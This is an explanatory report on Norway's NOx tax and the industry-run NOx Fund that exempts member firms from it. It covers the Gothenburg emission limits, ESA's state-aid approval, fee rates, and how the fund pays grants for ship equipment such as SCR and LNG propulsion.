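# Norway's industry-run NOx Fund and whether AI developers could use one like it

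## Nitrogen oxides, emission taxes and Norway's treaty limits

Norway has taxed emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of polluting gases, since 2007. Since 2008, firms have been able to avoid the tax by joining the NOx Agreement, a contract in which business organisations promise the state to cut the combined emissions of member firms. Member firms instead pay a lower fee per kilogram into the NOx Fund, which the business organisations run, and the fund spends the money on cutting member firms' emissions.

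### What NOx is and where it comes from

NOx means compounds of nitrogen and oxygen, mainly nitric oxide (NO) and nitrogen dioxide (NO2). They form when coal, oil, gas or diesel burns at high temperature, so ship engines, gas turbines on oil platforms and lorries all emit them.

Grieg, Bruvoll and colleagues (2024) describe the damage from NOx in *Evaluering av fritak for betaling av avgift på utslipp av NOX*, an evaluation that the consultancy Menon Economics carried out for Norway's environment ministry. NOx reacts with water and oxygen in the atmosphere and falls as acid rain, sometimes far from its source. The acid makes lakes and rivers unfit for fish, harms trees at high altitude and wears away buildings. NOx also over-fertilises vegetation and coastal waters. It reacts with volatile organic compounds (such as vapours from fuels and solvents) in sunlight to form ground-level ozone,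 which slows plant growth and lowers farm and forest yields. High levels of NO2, along with fine particles and sulphur oxides, are associated with heart and lung damage, and seem more weakly linked to kidney disease, neurological harm and cancer. The evaluation takes these associations from the American Lung Association, not from measurements in Norway.

Norway emitted 120,531 tonnes of NOx in 2024. *Avvikle eller videreføre avgift på NOX* (Finansdepartementet, 2026), the finance ministry's consultation paper on whether to keep the NOx tax, breaks the total down by source.

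| Source | Tonnes of NOx, 2024 | Share of total | Does the NOx tax apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 32,909 | 27.3% | Yes |
| Domestic shipping | 21,252 | 17.6% | Yes, for larger ships |
| Road traffic | 19,444 | 16.1% | No |
| Industry and mining | 12,920 | 10.7% | Yes, for energy production |
| Tractors, construction machinery and similar | 9,437 | 7.8% | No |
| Agriculture, excluding machinery | 7,056 | 5.9% | No |
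| Fishing | 5,546 | 4.6% | Yes, for larger vessels |
| Domestic aviation | 5,097 | 4.2% | Yes |
| Other | 6,870 | 5.7% | Varies |

The last column reflects the law's definition of the tax, which falls only on NOx from energy production and mostly on large machinery. *NOx tax*, a guide for firms from the tax administration, Skatteetaten, lists what is covered: propulsion machinery with a total capacity above 750 kilowatts (about 1,000 horsepower), engines, boilers and turbines above 10 megawatts, and flares, the open flames in which platforms and plants burn off gas. Cars, lorries, tractors and construction machinery fall below the first threshold. The agricultural emissions in the table are not taxed because they do not come from energy production. The sectors that the tax covers at least in part emitted 77,724 tonnes in 2024, just under two-thirds of the total. Very few firms pay the tax,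 however, because nearly all the others have joined the NOx Agreement. The rate for 2026 is NOK 26.94 per kilogram, and Finansdepartementet expects about NOK 45 million in revenue outside the offshore petroleum sector, which corresponds to roughly 1,700 tonnes of emissions.

The tax is meant to reduce Norway's total NOx emissions. It does not cover road vehicles, and traffic is the main source of NOx in Norwegian towns, so the tax does little for the air that most Norwegians breathe. The ministry expects little change in urban air quality if the tax is abolished.

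A fall in emissions from a taxed sector does not by itself show that the tax or the fund caused it. Over the past ten years, emissions fell by 48.1% in domestic shipping and 33.5% in oil and gas, but they fell by 58.0% in road traffic, which neither the tax nor the fund covers. Engines have also become cleaner for other reasons, including exhaust standards and the arrival of electric cars.

### The Gothenburg limits

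Acid rain crosses borders, so a country that cuts its own NOx shares the benefit with its neighbours and still suffers from their emissions. European countries have dealt with this through the Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, part of a 1979 United Nations convention on long-range air pollution, which sets each country a limit for each pollutant. Norway agreed to emit no more than 156,000 tonnes of NOx a year from 2010, which was 27% below its 1990 level. Under a 2012 revision, its emissions from 2020 must be at least 23% below their 2005 level. The original limit also bound Norway through its single-market agreement with the European Union, which in 2009 incorporated an EU directive with the same figure.

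Norway missed the first deadline. Grieg and colleagues report that it emitted just over 202,000 tonnes in 2010, about 46,000 over the limit, and did not get below the limit until 2014. It met the second limit in 2017, three years early.

Those two dates seem to be in the wrong order. A level 23% below that of 2005 is about 162,000 tonnes, which is looser than 156,000, so a country that met the first limit in 2014 should have met the second by then too. The dates probably rest on the figures available at the time, since Statistics Norway, the national statistics office, recalculates its series back to 1990 whenever its methods improve. Grieg and colleagues warn that their own chart, drawn from later data, does not show Norway meeting the limits in those years. Recalculation also affects compliance, because a limit in tonnes becomes harder to meet if a new method raises the estimates, whereas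 a percentage limit moves with the revised figure for 2005.

Norway's NOx emissions in 2024 were 42.7% below the 2005 level, more than the 23% cut that the revised protocol requires. Norway expects a stricter limit from 2030.

### How a tax on emissions works

A government that has promised to limit its country's total emissions still has to decide who should make the cuts. It could order every firm to cut by the same amount, but the cost of a cut varies greatly between firms, and the government usually doesn't know by how much.

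In this example, a ferry company and a factory each emit 100 tonnes of NOx a year. The numbers are invented, except for the tax rate of NOK 15 per kilogram, which Norway charged in 2007. Abatement means any measure that lowers emissions, such as exhaust cleaning or a new engine. A firm's marginal abatement cost is what it would pay to remove one more kilogram, and it normally rises as the firm removes more, because the firm makes the cheapest cuts first. The ferry company's marginal cost starts at zero and rises by NOK 0.25 per kilogram with every tonne it removes, while the factory's also starts at zero but rises by NOK 0.75.

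Now suppose the government orders each firm to cut 40 tonnes. Cutting the last kilogram costs the ferry company NOK 10 and the factory NOK 30. If the factory cut one kilogram less and the ferry company one kilogram more, the air would be just as clean and the two firms together would save about NOK 20. Cutting all 80 tonnes under the government's order costs NOK 800,000.

Under a tax of NOK 15 per kilogram, each firm cuts emissions until its marginal abatement cost reaches NOK 15, because beyond that point paying the tax is cheaper. The ferry company therefore removes 60 tonnes and the factory 20. The total is still 80 tonnes, but the abatement now costs only NOK 600,000, because the tax has shifted work to the firm that can do it more cheaply. The government has to measure emissions to charge the tax, but it does not need to know either firm's costs.

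This is the main reason economists like emission taxes, and it is why Grieg and colleagues judge that a NOx tax without exemptions would be the most cost-effective arrangement for Norway. They rely on theory and research literature, since Norway has never really tried such a tax. Even in 2007, when there was no agreement yet, firms knew one was coming and had good reason to delay investing until they could get a grant.

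### Why firms resist, and what a refund changes

The firms must also pay tax on their remaining emissions. The ferry company owes NOK 600,000 on its remaining 40 tonnes, and the factory owes NOK 1.2 million on its remaining 80. Together they spend NOK 600,000 on abatement and NOK 1.8 million on tax. The tax is a transfer rather than a cost to society, because the treasury can use the money for something else. But the firms still lose that money, and both would be better off under the wasteful order to cut 40 tonnes each.

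Firms that sell on world markets also complain that they cannot pass the tax on to customers. The EFTA Surveillance Authority (2008), the European body that had to approve Norway's exemption, accepted that most of the taxed firms were price takers, meaning they had to sell at the going international price. It treated their lobbying as evidence, reasoning that firms that could easily pass the tax on would have had little reason to press parliament for relief. That inference is rather generous to industry, because a firm that can pass on half of a tax will still fight it, and so may one that can easily afford it. The authority also noted that a tax of NOK 15 would hardly affect the costs of the offshore oil and gas sector because the sector was so profitable. Grieg and colleagues later found that full payment would have hurt some companies' results, but that most would have seen only a fairly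 small rise in operating costs.

Refunding an emission tax can remove much of the resistance to it, provided that the refund does not also remove the incentive to cut emissions. If a government returned to each firm exactly what that firm had paid, emitting would be free. The refund has to depend on something else, such as how much the firm produces or spends on abatement.

Suppose that the two firms pay into a common fund, and that the fund uses the money to reward cuts. With a fee of NOK 6 per kilogram emitted and a grant of NOK 9 per kilogram removed, a firm that removes one more kilogram saves NOK 6 and receives NOK 9, which makes NOK 15 in all. Its incentive is the same as under the full tax, so the ferry company again cuts 60 tonnes and the factory 20. The fund takes in NOK 720,000 on the remaining 120 tonnes and pays out NOK 720,000 for the 80 tonnes removed, so it breaks even. What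 each firm ends up paying, once abatement, taxes, fees and grants are all counted, is very different:

| Arrangement (each cuts 80 tonnes in total) | Ferry company pays, NOK | Factory pays, NOK | Both together, NOK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to cut 40 tonnes each | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 |
| Tax of 15 per kilogram | 1,050,000 | 1,350,000 | 2,400,000 |
| Fee of 6 and grant of 9 per kilogram | 150,000 | 450,000 | 600,000 |

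Both firms are now better off than under either alternative, and the environment is no worse off, but the treasury loses NOK 1.8 million. For Norway's actual fund, the EFTA Surveillance Authority recorded an estimate that the state would lose NOK 1.6 billion a year in revenue if every taxed firm joined. The fund's initial fees, NOK 11 per kilogram for offshore petroleum and NOK 4 for everyone else, were also well below the tax.

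The example makes the fund look better than it would in practice, because it assumes that the fund knows exactly what each firm would have emitted without a grant and so never pays for a cut that would have happened anyway. A tax office only needs to know what each firm actually emitted. The example also leaves out an advantage of the fund that the authority stressed in 2008: firms that pool their money can carry out measures that they would have trouble paying for alone. A small shipping company may know that a new engine would pay off under the tax but be unable to raise the cash for it.

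### Why a European authority has a say

Norway is outside the European Union but belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The EEA agreement restricts state aid, a public advantage to selected firms that can distort competition. The EFTA Surveillance Authority (ESA) enforces this restriction in the three countries, much as the European Commission does inside the EU. In 2008 ESA found that Norway's tax exemption met all four parts of the legal test for state aid. Exempt firms gained an economic advantage. The advantage came from state resources, because giving up tax that is due has the same effect on the budget as spending. It could distort competition and affect trade, because shipping and offshore petroleum compete internationally. Norway disputed the fourth part, that the exemption favoured certain firms, arguing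 that any taxed firm in any sector could join. ESA answered that the law left the ministry free to choose with whom it made agreements, and that this discretion was enough to make the exemption selective.

The EFTA Surveillance Authority (ESA) can approve state aid. Its current guidelines set two main conditions for reductions in environmental taxes, which its *Prolongation of the temporary NOx tax exemption* (2024) applies to Norway. The reductions must go to the firms that the tax hits hardest and that could not operate sustainably without relief, and they must lead to better environmental protection than there would be without them. Norway therefore has to argue that the agreement cuts more NOx than the tax would. It must also notify ESA and wait for a decision before the exemption takes effect, and each approval expires on a fixed date. Norway has obtained four approvals so far, in 2008,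 2011, 2018 and 2024. The latest covers 2026 and 2027, for which Norway estimated the lost tax revenue at about NOK 3.64 billion.

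## 2007–2008: The tax and the agreement that exempted firms from it

### Why Norway turned to a tax

Norway's parliament approved the Gothenburg Protocol in December 2000, but for the next five years the ministries could not agree on how to meet its limit. Riksrevisjonen (2008), the national audit office, found that a committee of officials from several ministries had not produced an overall plan or divided the cuts between sectors. The environment ministry blamed strong and conflicting sector interests. By the end of 2005, Norway had made about 28% of the cut required by 2010, while the eight other European countries the auditors compared it with had made 60% to 95% of theirs.

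The state already had the power to order cuts but made little use of it. The trade ministry opposed special Norwegian emission rules for ships because it thought they went against the country's traditional shipping policy. The pollution authority had set NOx limits for only three of the 47 offshore developments that started production after 2000, and 13 of the 14 ferroalloy plants the auditors examined had no NOx limit in 2006. When the petroleum authorities approved a new field, they generally asked for no more than the operator had proposed.

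Norway had also tried grants. From 1996 a programme called NOxRED paid for cleaner equipment on ships, and it could have cut emissions by up to 2,100 tonnes in 2006 if all the equipment had still been running. But owners had sold some of the ships abroad, and other equipment had gone out of use because it was expensive to run and the promised operating incentives never came. Even the full 2,100 tonnes would have been a small share of the 73,000 tonnes that ships emitted in 2005. The environment ministry said that the measures had been very cost-effective and that it had drawn on the experience when it negotiated the NOx Agreement.

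The government that took office in autumn 2005 wanted a measure that would work quickly and cover many emission sources at once. In its revised budget for 2006, it announced a NOx tax that would apply across sectors from 1 January 2007. The maritime authority, which had been drafting emission rules for ships, put that work aside.

### What the tax covered

The tax began at NOK 15 per kilogram of NOx and rose to NOK 15.39 in 2008. It covered the same large machinery and flares as it does today, which at the time produced about 55% of Norway's NOx emissions. The offshore petroleum industry had the most to pay. *Status innføring av NOx avgift* (Fosse, 2007), a presentation from the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, estimates the tax bill for the continental shelf at NOK 800–900 million a year, about half of what the tax would have raised without the exemption.

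Ships and aircraft travelling directly between Norway and a foreign port or airport were exempt from the tax, as were vessels fishing in distant waters, heritage vessels and museum railways. The tax probably left out international voyages because the Gothenburg limit applies only to emissions in Norway's national inventory. According to *Cutting NOx emissions*, an article published in about early 2010 by the environmental group AirClim, the tax applied to Norwegian-registered vessels within 250 nautical miles of the coast, but to foreign vessels only in Norwegian territorial waters. Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a Norwegian ship inspection and certification company, estimated that the tax covered 95% of the NOx from coastal shipping but only 60% of that from the fishing fleet. The tax also left out emissions from industrial processes, which the NOx Agreement later included.

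Firms reported their own emissions and paid the tax every quarter. By autumn 2007 the customs authority had not inspected any of them, because it thought inspections would be premature.

The government knew that a tax of NOK 15 per kilogram was not enough to meet the Gothenburg limit. The finance ministry expected the tax to cut emissions by about 25,000 tonnes by 2010, and the environment ministry did not think even that cut could be counted on by then. Norway needed to cut emissions by 39,000 tonnes from their 2006 level, which would take measures costing up to NOK 50–60 per kilogram. The finance ministry said it had started at a moderate rate partly to give firms time to adapt, and the government told parliament it might raise the rate before 2010. But for 2008 it proposed only a small adjustment, to NOK 15.39.

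### The exemption clause

The government proposed to give some of the money back by compensating ferries, railways, regional flights and other passenger transport that the state or the counties paid for, and by offering new NOxRED grants to shipping and fishing. But its proposal gave firms no way to replace the tax with an agreement. Parliament added this option when it adopted the budget. Its tax resolution exempted emission sources covered by an agreement with the state to reduce NOx "in accordance with a predetermined environmental target".

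The EFTA Surveillance Authority and Grieg and colleagues both report that the clause followed pressure from business organisations. One of them was the seafood federation FHL, now Sjømat Norge. FHL had worked for a long time with the Confederation of Norwegian Enterprise (NHO), the country's main employers' organisation, and other groups to let firms pay into a fund instead of paying the tax. In a statement on the finished agreement, it complained that the tax had so far gone to the treasury without paying for any cuts in emissions, and argued that with a fund the money could go where it did most for the environment.

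This complaint leaves out the incentive that the tax itself gives firms to cut emissions, whatever the treasury does with the revenue. The tax probably did achieve little in 2007, but partly because the exemption gave firms a reason to wait for grants. The finance ministry told the auditors in January 2008 that the exemption and the negotiations had probably kept the tax from having the effect the ministry had forecast.

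Parliament's finance committee attached conditions to the exemption. An agreement had to contain specific, dated emission cuts and do at least as much for the environment over time as the tax. Firms that had benefited from the compensation schemes could not join one. Firms would owe the tax again when the agreement ended. The committee also stressed that the state did not have to sign an agreement with anyone.

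### What the state gave and what it received

The environment ministry and 14 business organisations had agreed on the contents of the first NOx Agreement by March 2008. The organisations included NHO, the Norwegian Hospitality Association, and the associations for shipowners, the oil industry, fishermen and airlines. The organisations did not emit taxable NOx themselves, so each firm that wanted the exemption had to sign a separate contract, the Participant Agreement, which bound it to the state and to the fund.

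The organisations promised to cut annual emissions by 30,000 tonnes, from an estimated 128,000 to 98,000. They had to carry out measures worth 2,000 tonnes in 2008, 4,000 in 2009 and 24,000, four-fifths of the total, in 2010, though they could finish the last 7,000 tonnes during 2011. A shortfall in either of the first two years was added to the next year's target, and any surplus was deducted from it. After the experience with NOxRED, the agreement sensibly required firms to keep their measures working until at least the end of 2012.

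In return, the state exempted member firms from the tax from 1 January 2008 to 31 December 2010. If every taxed firm joined, this would cost the treasury NOK 4.8 billion over the three years. The state also gave up control of the money, since the agreement gave it no right to instruct the NOx Fund, whose board set the fees. The organisations still had to report on emissions and measures to the pollution authority, and the environment ministry decided each year whether they had met the target.

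A member firm had to pay its fee, report its emissions to the fund and, within two years, draw up a plan for cutting them. The plan also served as its application for a grant. The firm then had to carry out measures and follow the fund's decisions. The fund could fine a firm that failed to do so or, for serious breaches, expel it. An expelled firm owed the full tax from that day and had to return any grant money it had not spent on cutting NOx.

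Members also faced a collective penalty. If the organisations achieved less than 90% of the target for 2008 or 2009, or less than 100% of the target for 2010, every member owed a share of that year's tax equal to the shortfall. For example, if the organisations achieved 60% of the target, firms owed 40% of the tax. But a firm's fee and tax together could never exceed what it would have paid in tax without the exemption. The table applies these rules to 2008, using that year's tax rate and the initial fees.

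| Share of the 2008 target achieved | Offshore petroleum firm pays, NOK per kg | Other firm pays, NOK per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 11.00 | 4.00 |
| 80% | 14.08 | 7.08 |
| 60% | 15.39 | 10.16 |
| None | 15.39 | 15.39 |

In the worst case, then, a firm that joined paid the fund and the state as much in total as it would have paid outside the agreement. It also had to report emissions and carry out measures, but otherwise it had little to lose. By 1 July 2008, before ESA had approved the exemption, 450 firms had signed up. AirClim later put the agreement's coverage at more than 95% of taxed emissions.

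The penalty also did not depend on each firm's own record. A ferry company that had cleaned up its whole fleet would still owe tax if the other members fell short, and a firm that had done very little would avoid the tax if the others did well. The agreement left it to the fund to deal with firms that did little, through its grants, fines and power to expel members.

### Objections at the time

The finance ministry was the most important critic inside the government. In a letter to Riksrevisjonen dated 21 January 2008, it argued that a tax is a cost-effective answer to a problem that depends mainly on total emissions, because a tax applies across sectors. The ministry added that Parliament's exemption had changed the assumptions behind the tax, and the ministry had not assessed the exemption's consequences beforehand.

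The environment minister replied to the auditors on 10 March 2008, in a letter that incorporated comments from the finance ministry and three other ministries. The minister thought that combining the tax with the agreement was the best way to meet the Gothenburg limit. The minister expected the agreement to deliver the cuts Norway needed and to burden business less than a tax alone would, at a time when firms had to invest heavily in cleaner equipment.

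The minister's point about the burden on business is easy to accept, since a fee of NOK 4 is much less than a tax of NOK 15. The promise to deliver the necessary cuts was weaker. In its latest projection, the government expected Norway to emit 193,000 tonnes in 2010 without the tax or the agreement. The agreement's full cut of 30,000 tonnes would lower that to 163,000, still 7,000 above the limit, and the organisations had until the end of 2011 to finish. The minister said that newer figures might lower the projection and that the government was looking for further cuts outside the agreement. Norway missed the 2010 limit by a wide margin.

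The auditors criticised the tax on different grounds, finding that the government had proposed it without comparing it with other measures and with little study of how it would affect business. They could not establish why it had chosen a tax. The finance ministry answered that it had studied the consequences thoroughly and does not normally set out alternatives when it considers a tax workable. It also denied that the auditors could judge the matter by the civil service's internal rules. The auditors maintained their criticism. The limited preparation probably helped the business organisations, because a government that had not studied the alternatives would have found it hard to explain why their proposal was worse.

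The business side also disputed how much firms could do by 2010. NHO asked DNV to review the pollution authority's estimate that measures on ships could cut emissions by 26,000 tonnes. In March 2007 DNV estimated 9,000 to 16,000 tonnes less, mainly because suppliers could not deliver enough equipment in time and, in the lower estimate, because it assumed less ambitious measures. The pollution authority responded that the two analyses counted different numbers of ships. NHO had an interest in a low figure because it was negotiating a target, but the shortage of suppliers was a real obstacle. The agreement required the organisations to help expand the market for emission-cutting equipment.

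Some environmentalists approved of the result. AirClim wrote that emissions began to fall rapidly once the tax became a fund for investment. It reported that measures up to the end of 2009 would cut emissions by almost 12,000 tonnes, twice what the agreement required by then. This was an estimate, not a measured fall in Norway's emissions.

### How ESA came to approve the exemption

Norway notified ESA of the exemption on 14 May 2008, and ESA approved it on 16 July. Norway had argued that the exemption was not state aid, but ESA classed it as aid, partly because the ministry was free to choose its partners. As evidence of that freedom, ESA cited a statement by parliament's finance committee that the state did not have to sign an agreement with anyone.

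State aid can still be lawful, and ESA thought this aid was. Its guidelines required the exemption to improve environmental protection at least indirectly, without undermining the purpose of the tax. ESA accepted Norway's view that the agreement would produce larger and more predictable emission cuts than the tax, and it expected the fund to increase demand for cleaner technology. If the organisations missed their target, firms would owe part of the tax again, so the tax would still serve its purpose.

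Norway also had to show that the aid was necessary, which meant showing that it had chosen the beneficiaries by objective criteria, that the full tax would raise firms' costs substantially, and that firms could not pass those costs on to customers without losing considerable sales. On the choice of beneficiaries, ESA relied on the agreement being open to every taxed sector. It had rejected the same argument when Norway used it to deny that the exemption was state aid. The two findings are only narrowly compatible, because the law allowed the ministry to be selective but in this agreement it had not been. On costs, besides the argument about international prices, ESA pointed to domestic shipping, where fuel is a large share of production costs. It gave little weight to the exception it had noted, the offshore sector, which received about half of the tax relief.

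The last requirement was proportionality. Under the guidelines, firms normally had to keep paying at least 20% of an environmental tax or commit to an agreement that achieved as much as that payment would. Such an agreement needed clear targets, independent monitoring, periodic review and effective penalties. Norway chose the agreement. ESA accepted the pollution authority as monitor and an evaluation before May 2010 as the review. It judged the threat of losing the exemption to be a clear deterrent, although the cap meant that the collective penalty could at most return firms to what they would have paid in tax.

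The 20% rule set a low bar because the agreement only had to cut emissions by more than a tax of about NOK 3 per kilogram, a fifth of the full rate. The pollution authority estimated that the full tax would cut emissions by 26,500 tonnes by 2010, while DNV estimated 16,555 tonnes. ESA reasoned that a fifth of the tax would achieve considerably less than either estimate, so a firm commitment to cut 30,000 tonnes was more than enough.

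AirClim reports that the 30,000-tonne commitment was later lowered "somewhat" because better data showed that earlier figures had overstated emissions from ships. Grieg and colleagues give the target as 18,000 tonnes, with 12,000 instead of 24,000 for 2010. The 40% reduction seems large for a correction to the data. The new target was still above DNV's estimate of what the full tax would achieve, but well below the pollution authority's. If ships had emitted less than previously thought, both estimates were probably too high as well, so the agreement may still have promised more than the tax would have delivered, though the wide margin ESA had relied on in 2008 was gone.

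## 2008–2017: How the fund charges fees and pays for equipment

In about 2012 the Norwegian company Nordnorsk Shipping put into service the *Høydal*, a cargo ship that carries fish feed and runs on natural gas instead of diesel. Johnsen, the NOx Fund's managing director, puts the extra cost of the gas propulsion at NOK 29 million in *Emission reductions through the Norwegian NOx Fund*. The fund paid about NOK 23 million of that. To get this funding, shipowners had to follow a series of steps that changed little under the first two NOx Agreements, for 2008–2010 and 2011–2017.

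### Joining the fund and registering ships

A company joins by signing the Participant Agreement, and the fund then issues a certificate that the company can show to tax inspectors. The latest version, *Participant Agreement to the Environmental Agreement on NOx 2018–2025*, requires the company to register each ship by name and number, and the exemption does not cover unregistered ships. Once the company has its certificate, it cannot withdraw from the agreement on its own. A foreign shipowner must join through a Norwegian representative, who is jointly liable for what the owner owes the fund. Ships under any flag can receive grants.

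The fund had 938 member firms at the end of 2016, up from 490 in 2008, according to its annual report (NOx-fondet, 2017). The only taxed emitters still outside the fund were state bodies such as the armed forces, which pay the tax, and a few ships that entered taxable waters briefly. The number of firms grew faster than the fund's coverage because some shipping groups had split into smaller companies.

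### Reporting emissions and paying the fee

Every quarter the company reports its emissions through the fund's website. For a ship, it multiplies the tonnes of fuel burned by an emission factor, which is the kilograms of NOx the engine produces per tonne. Suppose a ship burns 620 tonnes in a quarter and has a factor of 35, which the fund uses in some of its own calculations. The ship has emitted 21,700 kilograms of NOx. At the fee of NOK 4 per kilogram, the company owes the fund NOK 86,800, whereas the tax at the 2015 rate would have been about NOK 416,000.

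The fund kept its fees unchanged for ten years, then raised them every year up to 2020, according to NOx-fondet's *Årsrapport 2019*.

| Year | NOx tax, NOK per kg | Fee for oil and gas, NOK per kg | Fee for shipping and others, NOK per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 15.39 | 11.00 | 4.00 |
| 2015 | 19.19 | 11.00 | 4.00 |
| 2016 | 21.17 | 11.00 | 4.00 |
| 2017 | 21.59 | 11.00 | 4.00 |
| 2018 | 21.94 | 12.00 | 6.00 |
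| 2019 | 22.27 | 14.50 | 8.50 |
| 2020 | 22.69 | 16.50 | 10.50 |

Membership became steadily more valuable because the tax rose while the fees stayed the same. A shipping company that was a member saved NOK 11.39 per kilogram of NOx in 2008 and NOK 17.59 in 2017. The fund says it later raised its fees because firms had already carried out many of the cheap measures and the agreement from 2018 required larger emissions cuts. That agreement also required the fund to narrow the gap between its two rates.

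Because oil and gas companies paid a higher rate, they funded much of the work on ships. From 2008 to 2016 they contributed NOK 3.97 billion of the fund's NOK 5.77 billion in fees, or 69%, while ships accounted for about 60% of the emission cuts. The transfer was somewhat smaller than this suggests, because the largest share of the cuts in shipping came from vessels that serve the oil and gas industry, and oil companies on long contracts with such vessels often pay some of their running costs.

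### The action plan

Under the 2018–2025 contract, the plan each company draws up in its first two years should contain feasible and cost-effective measures. The company calculates what a measure would save it over three years if it paid the full state tax. The measure is cost-effective if those savings cover the company's own costs after the grant, including lost production and future running costs.

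The fund can ask to see the plan and can order a new one if the company has based its application on clearly incorrect information. It also accepts that some companies will find nothing worth doing. The plan makes companies look for ways to cut emissions, but under the same contract, a company must carry out a specific measure only if the fund grants the money on the terms in the application. If the fund adds conditions that differ from those terms, the company doesn't have to go ahead.

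### The equipment

The most common way to clean a ship's exhaust is selective catalytic reduction (SCR). The system sprays urea, a nitrogen compound also used in fertiliser, into the hot exhaust, where it releases ammonia. The ammonia reacts with the NOx on the ceramic surfaces of a catalyst to form nitrogen and water. The ship can keep its diesel engine, but the crew must keep buying urea and replace the catalyst when it wears out.

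SCR cuts NOx by less at sea than the 90% that suppliers tend to promise. DNV (named DNV GL for part of this period), the certification company that checks applications for the fund, often lowered the figure to 70%. The systems it had verified by early 2017 achieved an average cut of 64%, because crews do not always run them well and they sometimes break down.

Gas-fuelled ships avoid producing most of the NOx. They carry liquefied natural gas (LNG), cooled to below −160°C so that it takes up about one six-hundredth of its volume as a gas. According to NOx-fondet's report for 2015, these ships emit 75–90% less NOx than ships running on diesel or oil, and between zero and about 25% less carbon dioxide. The tanks and engines are expensive. In 2008 only three ships in Norway other than ferries ran on LNG. By early 2016 the fund had promised grants to 64 gas-fuelled ships, including ferries, and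 shipyards had delivered 36 of them.

Owners can also replace a diesel engine or rebuild it so that combustion produces less NOx. This was popular at first because it was fairly simple, but over time fewer engines were left to rebuild. By the fund's count, such rebuilds fell from 23.6% of measures under the first agreement to 6.6% under the second, while the share of LNG rose from 3.2% to 21%.

Batteries can replace the engine on short routes, where the ship charges from the grid in port. The *Ampere*, the world's first battery-powered car ferry, received NOK 8.7 million for a verified cut of 25 tonnes a year. On longer routes, a battery can supply extra power when demand peaks so that the ship's diesel engine runs more evenly. An even load also helps an SCR system clean the exhaust. A ship with shore power switches off its engines in port and takes electricity from land.

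### How the fund calculates a grant

The fund pays a fixed amount for each kilogram by which the equipment cuts the ship's yearly emissions. It pays this amount only once, even if the equipment lasts for thirty years. Grants are also capped at a share of the cost, which was 80% for most equipment during the second agreement. For a new ship, the cost means the extra cost compared with a conventional new ship.

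The fund has changed the rates it pays several times. *The Norwegian NOx Fund* (Høibye 2012), a talk by the fund's manager at the time, lists rates of up to €44 per kilogram for LNG, €28 for most other measures and €13 for SCR. Support for SCR was also capped at only 60% of the cost. By early 2015 the fund paid less for LNG, but it raised all its rates on 3 November that year.

| Equipment | Rate in early 2015, NOK per kg of yearly reduction | Rate from November 2015 |
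|---|---|---|
| All-electric and plug-in hybrid ships | 300 | 500 |
| LNG on ships | 200 | 375 |
| Engine replacement, energy efficiency and most other measures | 200 | 250 |
| SCR on ships | 100 | 125 |

The fund gave two explanations for the increase. In its report for 2015, it attributed the increase to the fall in the oil price, which had reduced applications in the first half of the year. A year later, it said that the old rates no longer led to enough projects, because prices had risen and firms had used up the cheapest options. Applications rose after the change. The fund also lifted a limit of NOK 100 million per firm in 2016.

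From November 2015, the fund would pay three times as much for a kilogram removed with LNG as for one removed with SCR. This seems odd for a scheme meant to cut emissions cheaply. The fund's reasons were that gas propulsion lasts for more than thirty years and that suppliers needed enough orders to build up a market. The second agreement supported this choice by requiring the fund to prioritise measures with a lasting effect.

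SCR also has running costs, and the fund pays part of them. An owner can save money by not buying urea, but the ship then goes back to polluting. So during the second agreement the fund gave NOK 2.50 per kilogram of urea solution, up to 90% of the price. By the end of 2015 it had paid NOK 70.9 million for urea. It also helped owners replace worn catalysts, but of the 200 ships with SCR grants, only 18 had received money for this. The fund considered that number low, though it thought some owners had replaced catalysts without applying. Some systems with worn catalysts had probably become less effective.

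### What the fund refuses, and how it ranks applications

The fund does not pay for NOx cuts that the law already requires. It therefore turned down ferry companies that applied for funding for LNG or cleaner engines when the public tender for their route had demanded them. Under the second agreement, measures with state NOx grants did not count towards the target, nor did energy savings on new ships. The fund refused many applications for such savings. It also often rejected measures with small or uncertain effects. For example, a better propeller can save fuel, but the crew may use the extra thrust to sail faster.

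The fund was less strict about timing. During the second agreement it accepted applications for equipment that firms had already installed, as long as they applied before the end of 2017. Some owners may have installed equipment because they were counting on a grant, but others would have bought it anyway. The NOx Fund's *Application for financial support under the NOx Agreement 2018–2025* (2020), a guide for applicants, no longer allows support if the firm has already installed the equipment or signed a contract for it, unless the contract depends on the grant. For grants above NOK 30 million, the fund also assesses whether the measure would be profitable without support, and it may reduce or refuse the grant if it would. By 2020 the cap had fallen to 70% of the cost, and the rates were NOK 200 or 400 per kilogram.

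Under the 2008 contract, the fund should favour cost-effective measures with the largest NOx cuts. In practice it accepted applications all year round and paid the published rates, so it did much of its ranking by setting those rates. Under the more specific 2020 guide, when money runs short the fund favours applications that cost it little per kilogram of NOx cut, promise large cuts throughout the agreement period, and are likely to keep working in Norwegian waters. It also considers how much the applicant has already received. The fund can reduce, delay or refuse a grant even when the application meets all the conditions.

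### From application to payment

The company sends in a description of the equipment, its cost and the expected cut in emissions. DNV checks the technical and financial information and recommends a grant in consultation with the fund's staff. The staff pass a recommendation to the board, which decides. The process took about five or six weeks in 2015 and 2016.

By the end of March 2017 the fund had received 1,871 applications. DNV had verified 884 of the projects and provisionally verified another 23, and the fund had promised money to 159 more. The remaining 805, or 43%, had been withdrawn or refused. Owners withdrew when, for example, they decided not to build a ship or decided to use it outside Norway.

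After installing the equipment, the company submits a self-declaration, normally with measurements of emissions before and after, records of fuel use and proof of its costs. DNV reviews these documents and asks for more information if something is missing. For SCR, DNV calculates the cut in emissions from the amount of urea consumed, which makes it harder to claim credit for a system the crew has left switched off. New ships have no history to compare with, so DNV needs up to 12 months of operating data.

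The fund pays only after verification, often in instalments. If the actual cut is smaller than the company promised, the fund reduces the grant in proportion, so applicants have a reason to estimate cautiously. The SCR system on the supply ship *Normand Vision* qualified for about NOK 5.8 million in total, of which the fund had paid about NOK 3 million after the first verification. The total matches the old SCR rate of NOK 100 per kilogram, since DNV had provisionally verified a cut of 58 tonnes.

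A company still has obligations after it receives the grant. The second agreement required the business organisations to make sure that the equipment kept working until at least the end of 2018. NOxRED, the earlier state programme, had lost some of its effect because ships left the country. The 2020 guide tells owners to expect to repay some or all of the grant if they sell the ship abroad within two years and it no longer sails in taxable waters.

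### The sums for one ship

Nordnorsk Shipping expected the *Høydal* to emit 90 tonnes less NOx a year than a diesel ship, and DNV verified a cut of 78 tonnes. The shortfall did not reduce the grant, because the 80% cap had already limited it to about NOK 23 million.

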